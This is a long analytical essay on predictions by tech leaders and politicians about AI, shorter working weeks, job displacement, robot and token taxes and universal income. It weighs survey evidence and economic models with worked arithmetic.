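The six-country study is the most careful of the four-day-week trials, though it probably includes many of the same firms as the two trials before it. Fan, Schor and colleagues surveyed employees before the four-day week began and six months into it (*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*). Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10 (The Jerusalem Post). Employees at the 12 comparison firms did not report similar improvements. More than 90% of the organizations kept the arrangement, and employees still felt better a year in (Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*).

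Nature Human Behaviour first rejected the paper in March 2024, and the reviewers' objections, published in the journal's *Peer Review File*, apply to most of this research. One reviewer wrote that without a control group the improvements might reflect the passage of time, and that firms that volunteer are likely to show the largest benefits. Another pointed out that employees who want to keep their Fridays off have a reason to give favorable answers, and doubted that health care staff could make up for eight lost hours by "working smarter". The version published after an appeal has a comparison group of 12 firms, but they were all American and leaned toward nonprofits and social services (New Atlas).

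The evidence is weakest on productivity, which matters most for Huang's prediction. The six-country study did not measure productivity for whole companies. Its participants' hours fell by about five a week, less than the eight in a full day off, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Four-day work week benefits*. For someone working 40 hours, maintaining output after a five-hour cut would require a 14% rise in hourly productivity (40 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.14), compared with 25% for a full day off.

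Microsoft Japan reported a 40% productivity gain from its four-day week trial, but it measured productivity as sales per employee over a single month. It had also capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, which it could have done without shortening the week.

The firms in these trials found the time mainly by reorganizing their work and dropping pointless meetings, not by using AI. If those changes can save several hours a week, many employers could have offered a shorter week long ago and chose not to. In Schawbel's 2018 survey, 45% of employees thought they could do their job in five hours a day without interruptions, yet many worked more than 40 hours a week. The trials are decent evidence that a shorter week is practical in many offices, but little evidence that another productivity gain will bring it about.

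Some companies have also given up the four-day week. Safeguard Global, which handles employment for other firms, made it mandatory. Workloads stayed the same, so some employees worked longer days from Monday to Thursday and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays, and the company dropped the rule (Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026)). Huang's two predictions could both come true in this way, with people working four busier days and being no better off.

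### Do people who use AI work fewer hours?

So far, AI seems to have changed what people do at work much more than how long they work. The most reliable evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI, such as accounting and customer support, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Hours changed by almost the same amount for workers who had adopted chatbots as for similar workers who had not, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%, or about 45 minutes of a 37-hour Danish week. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

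*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a Bank of Korea study, reports a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 South Korean workers about their actual working time, excluding breaks and idle periods. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported that it had cut this time by 3.8%, or an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across the whole workforce, including people who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%, or about 34 minutes, whereas a four-day week would require a saving of eight hours.

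The Korean workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job, finishing the same work with less effort but not going home earlier. Employees can do this only while their employers don't notice or don't mind. Once managers learn how long a task now takes, they could assign more work, and the leisure would disappear without any change in official hours.

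Some executives say they are doing this. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had reduced eight hours of work to two, "but now I can get 20 hours of work". Lichtenberg also cites a University of California, Berkeley, study in which technology workers who used AI felt more capable but also "busier, more stretched, or less able to fully disconnect". These are small, selective examples, but they match Huang's account of his own working life.

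One American study suggests that AI lengthens the week. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries of how people spent a single day. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the working week grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up a ranking of AI exposure than in one a quarter of the way up. The increase was largest where a few employers dominate the local job market or where strong competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, both of which make it hard for workers to claim the gains.

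The figure of 3.75 hours is hard to believe as an effect of ChatGPT alone. The diaries end in 2023, when many people in exposed jobs had not yet used it, and the study measures exposure rather than use. Other changes in office jobs that year, such as the gradual return from remote work, may have contributed. The Danish study is better evidence on this point because it separates users from non-users. However, payroll records can miss unpaid evening work that diaries pick up, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. The finding about bargaining power is also what we would expect from the insurance office example.

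Saving time on one activity doesn't necessarily shorten the working day either. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which regular use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant cut the time workers spent on email by more than 3.5 hours a week. The paper nevertheless describes its mixed results as consistent with the Danish finding of no measurable change in working hours.

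Most of this evidence predates the AI agents of 2026, which can often finish a day's software work alone, so the savings are probably larger now. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, November 2026) gives the most recent figure: 43% of British company directors say AI has shortened the working day. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey came from monday.com, which sells workplace software, and directors have more freedom than their staff to leave early.

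### Gates's two days and Yuan's three or four

Gates has suggested a much shorter week than Huang. On *The Tonight Show* in February 2025, he asked, "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" In March, Fortune's *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming* (Fore, 2025) presented his question as a forecast. Gates had been more tentative in 2023, when he said on Trevor Noah's podcast that society might "eventually" reach a three-day week and that "the purpose of life is not just to do jobs". Later coverage has merged the two occasions. In *Zoom's CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon*, Burleigh puts the podcast remark straight after the question, as if Gates had said both on television.

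The identity gives a rough test of Gates's suggestion. Producing today's output in two days instead of five would require productivity to rise two and a half times. Doing so within his ten-year horizon would take growth of 9.6% a year, nearly five times the long-run American average of about 2%. A three-day week would need 5.2% a year. Both figures assume that people want no more goods and services than they have now, which has not been true of any decade since Keynes wrote. A four-day week needs only 2.3% a year, so Huang's prediction requires no great acceleration, but people would have to stop taking nearly all of the gain as income.

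Eric Yuan, the chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, was less hesitant than either. "Every company will support three days, four days a week," he told The New York Times in September 2025. Burleigh reports that Yuan also expects AI to eliminate some jobs, so his prediction matches the mixed case in the table, with fewer workers and shorter hours for those who remain.

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, has predicted a three-and-a-half-day working week within a few decades. Fore notes that his bank requires staff to be in the office five days a week. Executives who forecast a shorter week could already give their employees one, and their reluctance to do so is a better guide to the next few years than their forecasts.

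### Sanders's 32-hour bill

Sanders does not expect employers to shorten the week voluntarily. In March 2024 he introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which would have lowered the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting weekly pay to match. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended, but he has continued to argue for a 32-hour week as the way to give workers a share of what AI produces.

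The bill would have worked by making the fifth day expensive. A worker who earns $30 an hour gets $1,200 for 40 hours. If she keeps that pay for 32 hours, her hourly rate becomes $37.50, and each hour beyond 32 costs the employer one and a half times as much, or $56.25. Keeping her for all 40 hours would cost $1,650 a week, 37.5% more than before. Many employers would give workers the fifth day off, and some would hire other people to cover it.

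Whether employers could afford a four-day week without cutting weekly pay depends on productivity. After a 25% gain, workers would produce as much in 32 hours as they did in 40, and labor would cost the same per unit of output. The savings that Suh and Oh found in Korea were far smaller, so on that evidence most of the cost would fall on profits, prices or later pay raises. If employers froze hourly pay until productivity caught up, and productivity grew by its usual 2% a year, the freeze would last about eleven years. Workers would forgo raises in exchange for the day off, which some might still think worthwhile.

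The law would also not cover many of the people whose work AI speeds up most. Federal overtime rules exempt most salaried managers and professionals who earn above a fairly low threshold, so a lawyer or senior programmer could keep working 50 hours a week for the same salary.

France tried something similar from 2000, when it cut the legal week from 39 hours to 35, with subsidies to help employers keep pay unchanged. The law gave employees more free time, which Huang hopes for, but most economists who studied it found little or no increase in employment. It is therefore not good evidence that shorter hours would prevent the unemployment Hinton fears.

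## Gates on work that no longer needs people

Gates made his best-known remark about AI and work on *The Tonight Show* on 4 February 2025, while promoting a memoir. Jimmy Fallon asked him to explain AI in simple terms. According to TheWrap's *Bill Gates Predicts We Won't Need Humans 'For Most Things'*, Gates said that a great doctor or teacher is rare today, but that over the next decade AI would make great medical advice and tutoring "free, commonplace". He said this would solve problems such as the shortage of doctors but bring a lot of change. Fallon asked, "Will we need humans?" Gates replied, "Not for most things."

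Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* reports more of what Gates said next. "Well, we'll decide," he said. People would reserve some activities for themselves, such as baseball, since nobody would want to watch computers play it. But making things, moving things and growing food would "over time" become "basically solved problems". He also wondered aloud about a two- or three-day working week, and called the future of jobs "a little bit unknown".

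Gates gave a ten-year horizon only for expert advice, which software can supply. He gave no date for factories, transport and farms, which also need robots. News reports usually apply the ten years to his whole remark. NBC DFW's *Bill Gates*, for example, opens by saying that people will no longer be needed for most things "over the next decade".

### What "not needed" could mean

Gates's answer runs together three claims about a piece of work:

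- **Ability:** a machine can do it as well as a person.
- **Cost:** the machine is cheaper.
- **Preference:** nobody wants a person to do it, or at least not enough to pay extra.

If any of the three is false, employers still have a commercial reason to hire people for the work. Four examples show how much the three can vary from case to case.

| Work | Ability | Cost | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
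| Diagnosing an illness | True for many conditions, less so when someone has to examine the patient | Software is far cheaper per question | Most patients mainly want the right answer, but many want a doctor to explain a bad one |
| Teaching a school lesson | Software can explain fractions but cannot keep 25 children in order | Cheap for the explanation only | Parents of young children want an adult in the room |
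| Playing a baseball game | No robot team exists | Unknown | Fans pay to watch people |
| Caring for a dying parent | Robots cannot yet wash and lift a frail person safely | Unknown until they can | Many families want a person, if they can afford one |

Gates's prediction fits diagnosis best. Even when all three claims are true, though, licensing and insurance rules can keep a doctor in the job, as they have helped to do in radiology. In a school, the claims hold for explaining the material but not for looking after the class, so AI could take over much of the lesson without replacing the teacher.

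Baseball players are the safest of the four. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet people still follow human champions. But this preference protects few workers. Major League Baseball has 30 teams with 26 active players each, or 780 jobs.

Care is harder to classify because people's choices also depend on price. A daughter may strongly prefer a human caregiver at $20 an hour and still choose a robot at $2, especially at night.

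### How people can keep paid work when machines are better at everything

Even if machines could do every job better than people, employers might still hire people because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other valuable work to do it than anyone else would.

Suppose an AI system can settle 20 insurance claims in an hour and a clerk can settle two. A drug company would pay $300 for an hour of the system's computing, but an hour of the clerk's time is worth perhaps 30 cents to the company's research. The system is ten times as good as the clerk at claims and a thousand times as good at drug research. If the system spends an hour settling 20 claims, $300 of research is lost. Clerks would need ten hours to settle them, but only $3 of research would be lost, so it makes sense to leave the claims to the clerks.

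The example also puts a limit on the clerk's pay. The insurer would have to outbid the drug company for the machine, so each claim would cost it $300 ÷ 20 = $15. A clerk who settles two an hour is therefore worth up to $30 an hour:

highest wage = price of a machine-hour × (clerk's claims per hour ÷ machine's claims per hour)

| Price of a machine-hour | Machine's claims per hour | Cost per claim | Clerk's highest hourly wage |
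|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 20 | $15 | $30 |
| $600 | 20 | $30 | $60 |
| $60 | 20 | $3 | $6 |
| $300 | 200 | $1.50 | $3 |

The clerk has a comparative advantage in claims in every row, but in the last two she could earn less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but does not guarantee that the pay will cover food and rent.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about which row is more realistic. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that a richer world will find ever more valuable uses for computing power, so using it for ordinary work will stay expensive, as in the $600 row. He claims only that well-paid human work is possible, and his argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Horses lost their jobs to motor vehicles partly because stables took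 up city land that had more profitable uses. If data centers competed with people for energy and land in the same way, wages might not cover the cost of living, so Smith favors some legal limit on how much data centers can use.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes up that possibility. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work, which means that building more of it is like adding workers to the economy. Invented numbers can illustrate his model. Suppose that

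output = technology × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

and that a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If AI multiplies the labor supply by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60% (10^−0.4 ≈ 0.40). If factories and other capital also grow tenfold, it falls by only 21% (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79), because land is still fixed. A 26% improvement in technology would then restore it.

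Barnett expects technology to keep ahead for a while but eventually to reach physical limits. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These probabilities come from his own judgment rather than from the model. He also points out that people could live well on dividends or government payments even if nobody could live on a wage.

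Smith is right that comparative advantage still applies when AI is abundant, but he gives little reason to think the price of a machine-hour will keep rising. The drug company will use its first machine-hours on its most promising research and later ones on less promising work, so each additional hour will be worth less to it. Wages will hold up only if people find valuable new uses for compute as fast as companies add it.

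### Restrepo's economy in which "we won't be missed"

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would happen if compute kept growing and AI could do all valuable work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two assumptions: that enough compute can do any kind of work people do, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work, he writes the amount done as

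*X* = *L* + *Q* ÷ *α*

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is the compute devoted to that work and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. If *α* is 50, it takes 50 units of compute to do what a person does in an hour.

He then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, which cannot continue unless more of this work is done or it becomes extremely valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and academic economics as examples.

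In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might suggest that people and AI would specialize in different essential tasks. This is because the number of people is roughly fixed. If only people grew food, food production would hold back an economy whose compute kept expanding, so it would eventually be worth using compute on farms as well. People could still work beside the machines or do supplementary work that nobody bothers to automate. In Fortune's (2026) summary of his view, this remaining work is not "important enough to bother replacing".

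Wages follow the rule from the claims example. If a unit of compute can produce 40 cents' worth of output and it takes 50 units to replace an hour of someone's work, that hour is worth $20. People who do supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than this limit, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work. Restrepo assumes that no fixed resource, such as land, limits production, so compute keeps a steady value however much of it there is. Wages therefore do not collapse as they do in Barnett's model.

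Labor's share of income is a different matter. If *H* is the compute needed to replace all human work and *Q* is now the total supply of compute, the share is at most

*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*)

When compute can do as much as all workers combined, workers get at most half of all income. When it can do nine times as much, they get at most 10%, and when it can do 99 times as much, at most 1%. Each worker's pay could be the same in all three cases. Workers' share tends toward zero because the rest of the economy grows and nearly all the new income goes to the owners of compute.

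Restrepo even concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that if they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old pay. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with data centers for land or energy.

People in this economy may all have jobs, but output would hardly fall if half of them stopped working. Gates's prediction that people won't be needed "for most things" could therefore come true without any rise in unemployment. Workers would, however, lose bargaining power, because a strike would barely reduce output.

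The model does not predict when this will happen. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could together perform 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. On those figures, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If compute doubled every year from 2023, it would match the brains of all 8 billion people between about 2039 and 2046. But an AI system may need far less compute than a brain to settle an insurance claim, so office workers could be affected much earlier.

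Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the model, object that compute cannot replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what fans pay for. Restrepo had anticipated a similar objection about therapists. He imagines an AI system as good as the world's best therapists and always available, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from superhuman medical care because it lacked a human touch. His answer is convincing when people want a result, such as a recovery, but not for baseball, where fans want to watch people play. Thompson and colleagues accept that this exception may not matter much for growth, since the economy can expand without more baseball.

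Thompson and colleagues have more serious doubts about wages. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI at all, which leaves open whether workers would gain compared with today's partly automated economy. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is divided. Restrepo himself expects trouble during the transition to full automation. If AI's abilities limit automation, rather than a shortage of compute, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that only people with her skills could do.

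Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in the performance per dollar of ordinary processors fell from 48% in the decade after 1994 to 8% between 2008 and 2013. Those figures end before the AI boom, and AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they show that rapid growth in compute is not guaranteed.

### Gates's essay of August 2026

According to eWeek's *Bill Gates*, Gates wrote in a January 2026 letter that AI was already affecting jobs, that the impact would grow over five years and that governments should use 2026 to prepare. He also said that AI made software developers at least twice as efficient, but that demand for computing had grown in the past as its cost fell.

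On 26 August, ten days after Fortune reissued its comparison, Gates published a much gloomier essay on his website, Gates Notes. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, he writes, "Many jobs will disappear forever." He says AI may not push American unemployment to the level of 1933, when it reached about 25%, but that the effect "will not go away with an economic cycle". He thinks entry-level and mid-level jobs are most at risk, starting with sales, customer support, programming and paralegal work. He expects robots to begin competing with people for some physical tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade.

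Gates gives several reasons why this transition will differ from earlier ones. When machines replaced farm workers, people moved into jobs that required human thinking, which AI can now replace. This is close to Hinton's claim that displaced workers will have no other jobs to go to. *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (Gates, 2026), an Italian translation of the whole essay, includes his other reasons. AI will affect many industries at once, within a decade instead of several generations. The personal computer took about twenty years to change office work because companies had to wait for software and lower prices, and staff had to learn to use it. AI runs on devices people already own and understands ordinary language. Once one company uses it to cut prices, its competitors will have to follow.

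The speed of change matters even if AI never learns to do everything. In an occupation where careers last 40 years, about a quarter of the workers retire in a decade. Over its long decline, American farming's share of employment fell by an average of roughly 2.4% a year, which is close to the rate at which people retire, so much of the change could happen because farmers' children chose other work. If AI halved an occupation in ten years, a quarter of its workers would have to leave in mid-career, even if employers hired no young people. Some would have changed occupation anyway, but many would not.

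Gates is less convincing on how quickly employers will adopt AI. A company can open a chatbot in minutes, but it still has to connect AI to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. He partly concedes this when he says the biggest change for workers will come once AI makes almost no errors and can run without a person checking it. Anil Gupta, a professor at the University of Maryland, argues that hiring data do not yet show the disruption Gates describes. Gupta would prefer a four-day week if displacement grows, according to the university's Smith School in *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026).

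### Jobs reserved for people

Gates proposes a category he calls Human Reserved, for work that a society keeps for people even where machines could do it. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. Paid caregivers looked after his father day and night before he died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They knew when he was hungry even when he could not tell them. Gates thinks no robot could or should have replaced them.

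In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates described two ways of reserving jobs for people. Society would permanently reserve some work that he suggested people do better, such as childcare and jury service. It would temporarily protect other jobs for workers who could not realistically start again. His example in the essay is a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction and would not find elder care fulfilling.

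Baseball, the example Gates gave on television, needs no such protection, because fans already insist on human players. Reserving jobs for people by law makes a difference only where employers would otherwise choose machines, so somebody has to pay for it. Gates imagines a $20-an-hour worker losing a job to a $10-an-hour robot. Keeping that worker would cost the employer or its customers an extra $10 an hour.

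The alternative is to let the robot do the work and make up the worker's lost income. This costs $6 an hour if the worker finds another job at $14 an hour, and the full $20 if the worker can find nothing. On these figures, reserving the job is cheaper whenever the worker's next job would pay under $10 an hour. The economic case for Human Reserved is therefore strongest for people like Gates's construction worker and weak for a 25-year-old who can retrain.

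Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" society might initially reserve 40% of jobs for people, and that he could not get to a higher figure. The United States has about 160 million employees, so that would protect about 64 million jobs and leave 96 million open to automation. The 96 million happens to be close to the Senate staff's 97 million, but Gates did not say that all the unprotected jobs would disappear.

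Gates admits he does not know who would choose the reserved jobs, how governments would stop companies from cheating or what would happen to trade. The trade problem is serious for manufacturing, because a country that reserved factory jobs could lose customers to one that used robots. It is much smaller for construction and care, which have to be done where the customers are.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni calls Human Reserved Gates's best idea but also his "most privileged one". He notes in GeekWire that median pay for home care aides is $34,900 a year and that the United States will have about 765,000 openings for them each year through 2034. Covering every hour of the week takes 4.2 full-time aides, or about $147,000 a year in wages alone. Few families can pay that, and a rule against robots would not help them find or afford an aide. Etzioni would use machines for the hours that nobody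 covers. He has an interest in the matter, since he is on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for old people, but the shortage of aides is real. Gates partly allows for it, saying that a country like Japan, with too few young workers, might welcome robot caregivers.

### Taxes on robots and AI use

Gates first proposed a robot tax in 2017. He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot doing the same work should face a similar tax (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). The 2026 essay adds a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies use to bill customers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) also support a token tax in *Position*, describing it as a surcharge on the use of AI models that customers pay at the point of sale. In August, Representative Greg Casar proposed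 a bill with such a tax, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.

Gates argues that the present system encourages automation because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. He is right about payroll tax, which adds 7.65%, or $3,825, to the cost of a $50,000 worker. The deduction is a weaker argument, since employers can deduct wages immediately too. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, the tax analyst Adam Michel rejects the premise that American law undertaxes capital relative to labor. Etzioni accepts that premise and would adopt the robot tax "tomorrow".

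Etzioni opposes the token tax, which he compares to taxing keystrokes, because token use is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has replaced. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor might use more tokens than a system that replaces 40 call center workers. Companies could also run models on their own computers or in countries without the tax. Gates wants to exempt beneficial uses such as education, but tax officials would then have to decide which uses qualify.

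Etzioni also objects that the tax base would shrink as displacement grew, which is only partly right. He points to the price of a given level of AI performance, which fell 280-fold in about two years, from $20 per million tokens to seven cents. But falling prices would not shrink the base of a fixed charge per token, and revenue also depends on how many tokens customers buy.

The sums are still daunting. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will displace 15 million workers over ten years. If they all lost average pay of $81,000 and found no other work, the government would lose about $186 billion a year in payroll taxes. Replacing that revenue would take a 42% tax on AI companies' sales if those sales were $440 billion a year, the amount needed to recover a trillion-dollar investment on the assumptions used earlier for Hinton's argument. Most displaced workers would probably find other jobs, so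 the real loss should be smaller, but Gates also wants the tax to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

Gates argues that economists who call such taxes inefficient overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country made rich by AI can afford some waste. Huang rejects the proposal. In *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026), he says he supports taxes in general but sees "something very, very different" from Gates, because he expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

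### How far Gates has moved toward Hinton

Gates has changed his mind less about what machines will be able to do than about what this will mean for workers. In February 2025 he already said that people would not be needed for most things, but he talked mainly about free medical advice and more leisure. That August he said experts could not tell whether AI would replace people in one year or ten (Coacci, 2025, *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’ even*). A year later he told Axios that he would stake his reputation on AI being "very bad for the job market".

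Gates has also changed his mind about slowing AI down. Good Morning America notes that he seemed to reject a pause in an earlier interview, but says in the essay that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide. He does not expect anyone to produce one.

This brings him close to Hinton on several points: AI can replace human thinking, new jobs will be far fewer than those lost, and people who lose work lose more than income. But Gates's forecast about new jobs applies only if governments fail to adopt the right policies. He also expects growing demand to save some jobs in software, where Hinton predicted that projects would need very few people. Hinton calls massive unemployment very likely, but Gates gives no figure for unemployment and says it may never reach its 1933 level.

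## Musk's prediction that work becomes optional

Gates wants society to choose which jobs to keep for people, but Musk expects that choice to matter much less because nobody will need a job to live well. Hilotin reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in 2023 that AI would bring an "age of abundance" and a "universal high income". Musk made the version of this prediction that Fortune compared with Hinton's warning in 2025, and he has changed it several times since.

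### From "10, 20 years" to 2036

| Date | Occasion | Prediction | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | US-Saudi Investment Forum | Work will be optional in "10, 20 years or something like that" | 2035 to 2045 |
| 30 November 2025 | Nikhil Kamath's podcast | Work will be optional in under 20 years, perhaps 10 or 15 | 2035 to 2045 |
| 17 April 2026 | Post on X | Federal checks should provide a universal high income | None |
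| 23 July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | "money won't matter in 2036" | 2036 |
| 29 September 2026 | Press briefing at the White House | A universal high income is the likeliest outcome, and jobs will change | None |

Musk was vague at the forum. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes him as saying "I don't know what long term is" before giving his range, and he added that getting there would take a lot of work. He was firmer on the podcast. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he acknowledges that people could replay the recording in 20 years and call the prediction ridiculous, but says he thinks it will come true.

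Musk's earlier versions described only a pleasant future without jobs, but his April post included a policy. He called federal checks "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". In June he suggested sending the money directly from the Treasury, but The American Bazaar (2026) notes that he gave no funding mechanism or timeline.

The most extreme part of Musk's prediction is that money will stop being relevant. In November 2025 he said this would happen "if you go out long enough". In the July 2026 interview he brought it forward to 2036, close to the earliest date he had given for work becoming optional.

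By September Musk sounded more like Huang. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare than Elon* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he promised everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs "have always changed" and gave the example of the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand. But if workers will move to new jobs, as those clerks did, they will not need a universal income. He may mean that jobs will change for some years and then disappear, although he did not say so.

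### When is work optional?

Musk usually explains optional work by comparing it to growing vegetables. Growing them in a backyard is much harder than buying them, he said at the forum, but some people do it because they like it. He thinks work will be optional in the same way once machines make jobs unnecessary for getting goods and services.

The comparison to growing vegetables assumes that people have money to buy them. Most people can buy their vegetables because they earn wages doing something else, but a family with a plot of land and no income has to grow what it eats. Gardeners also rarely sell what they grow, and if paid work became a hobby in this sense, people who wanted more than the universal income might find nobody willing to pay for their labor.

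Work is optional for a person if the income they would have without working is enough for a comfortable life and they can rely on it to continue. Unemployment means having no job and looking for one. Suppose that a comfortable life costs $60,000 a year, slightly less than a typical full-time American worker earns. Four people without jobs could then be in very different situations:

| Person | Yearly income without a job | Official status | Is work optional? |
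|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | $60,000 from a pension | Outside the labor force | Yes |
| Heir | $60,000 from inherited shares | Outside the labor force | Yes |
| Laid-off worker without savings | Nothing once benefits run out | Unemployed while looking for work | No |
| Worker on a guaranteed income | $60,000 from the government | Unemployed if looking for work, otherwise outside the labor force | Yes, while the payments last |

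The average Social Security retirement benefit is only about $24,000 a year, so many real American pensioners would not meet this definition. Unemployment insurance does not make work optional either, because it runs out, usually within six months, and recipients have to look for a job.

A worker on a guaranteed income can turn down a bad job as easily as an heir can. Unlike the heir, though, the worker does not own the source of the income and depends on Congress to keep paying it.

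### Can machines make everything abundant?

Musk's argument has four premises:

1. AI and robots will be able to produce nearly everything people want.
2. They will produce so much of it that goods and services become abundant.
3. Prices will fall as a result.
4. Everyone will receive a large enough share to live well.

The first premise depends on robots as well as software. Physical tasks make up about half of work in the American economy, according to Acemoglu. If AI did all the desk work and physical work took as long as before, the same workforce could produce at most twice as much (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). In the July interview, Musk used the example of output rising by 1,000%, to eleven times its current level. Each unit of output would then need only an eleventh of today's labor, so robots would also have to take over more than four-fifths of the physical work (1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.82).

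Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that full automation is coming but doubts his timeline. In *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, Rogelberg (2026) reports her view that robots are still expensive and highly specialized. She argues that further progress tends to get harder because engineers have been improving machines since the industrial revolution. Her argument is weaker if AI can speed up robot design, but factories would still have to build and maintain every robot.

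The second premise is that people's wants have a limit. On the podcast, Musk said that people can eat only so much food, and that AI and robots would eventually "run out of things to do to make the humans happy". Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, criticized this premise in April 2026, saying that Musk was treating both jobs and consumer demand as finite (Business Today, 2026). Sanyal argued that by that logic there should be no jobs or inflation today, because people already have more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined.

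Sanyal is persuasive about demand, since Americans are more than twenty times as rich as they were in 1800 and still want bigger houses and better medical care. His point about jobs is open to Hinton's reply that AI could do the new jobs too. Asked what those jobs would be, Sanyal said they were as hard to predict as the effects of electricity were in the late nineteenth century. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives workers no more to rely on than Musk's promise does.

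Work could become optional even if people always wanted more, since they would need only enough to live comfortably. But several things people want would stay scarce no matter how many robots there were.

Land is the clearest example. In Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, objects that if everyone gets a large check, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools". Robots can build more houses, but they can't put them all near the same beach or good school.

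Vinod Khosla, a technology investor who shares much of Musk's optimism, predicts that by 2040 an income of $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does today, including a house (Fortune (2026)). Prices would have to fall by about 15% a year. If $20,000 of today's $100,000 goes on land, and land prices stay the same, land alone will cost twice the $10,000 income. Land prices could even rise, because households that spend less on everything else will have more to bid for a good location.

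Musk accepts that energy will stay scarce. At the forum he said that power, electricity and mass would still be constraints, and on the podcast he called energy "the true currency". This scarcity undermines his claim that money will stop mattering, because somebody has to decide whether a megawatt-hour goes to a hospital or a data center. If people pay for it with energy credits, the credits are money. *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, published by the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that businesses also need prices to compare the costs of different ways of making things.

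Status is scarce by definition, since only one person in ten can be in the top tenth. When Kamath asked what people would compete for if everybody had enough, Musk said he was "not exactly sure".

### Would the checks cause inflation?

Musk argued in April that the checks would not cause inflation, because output would grow faster than the money supply. In July he called this "just a statement of fact". A standard identity in economics is close to what he has in mind:

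inflation ≈ money growth + growth in how often each dollar is spent − output growth

The Mises Institute article objects that Musk ignores how quickly people spend money. If people decide to hold less money and spend it faster, prices can rise even when output grows faster than the money supply.

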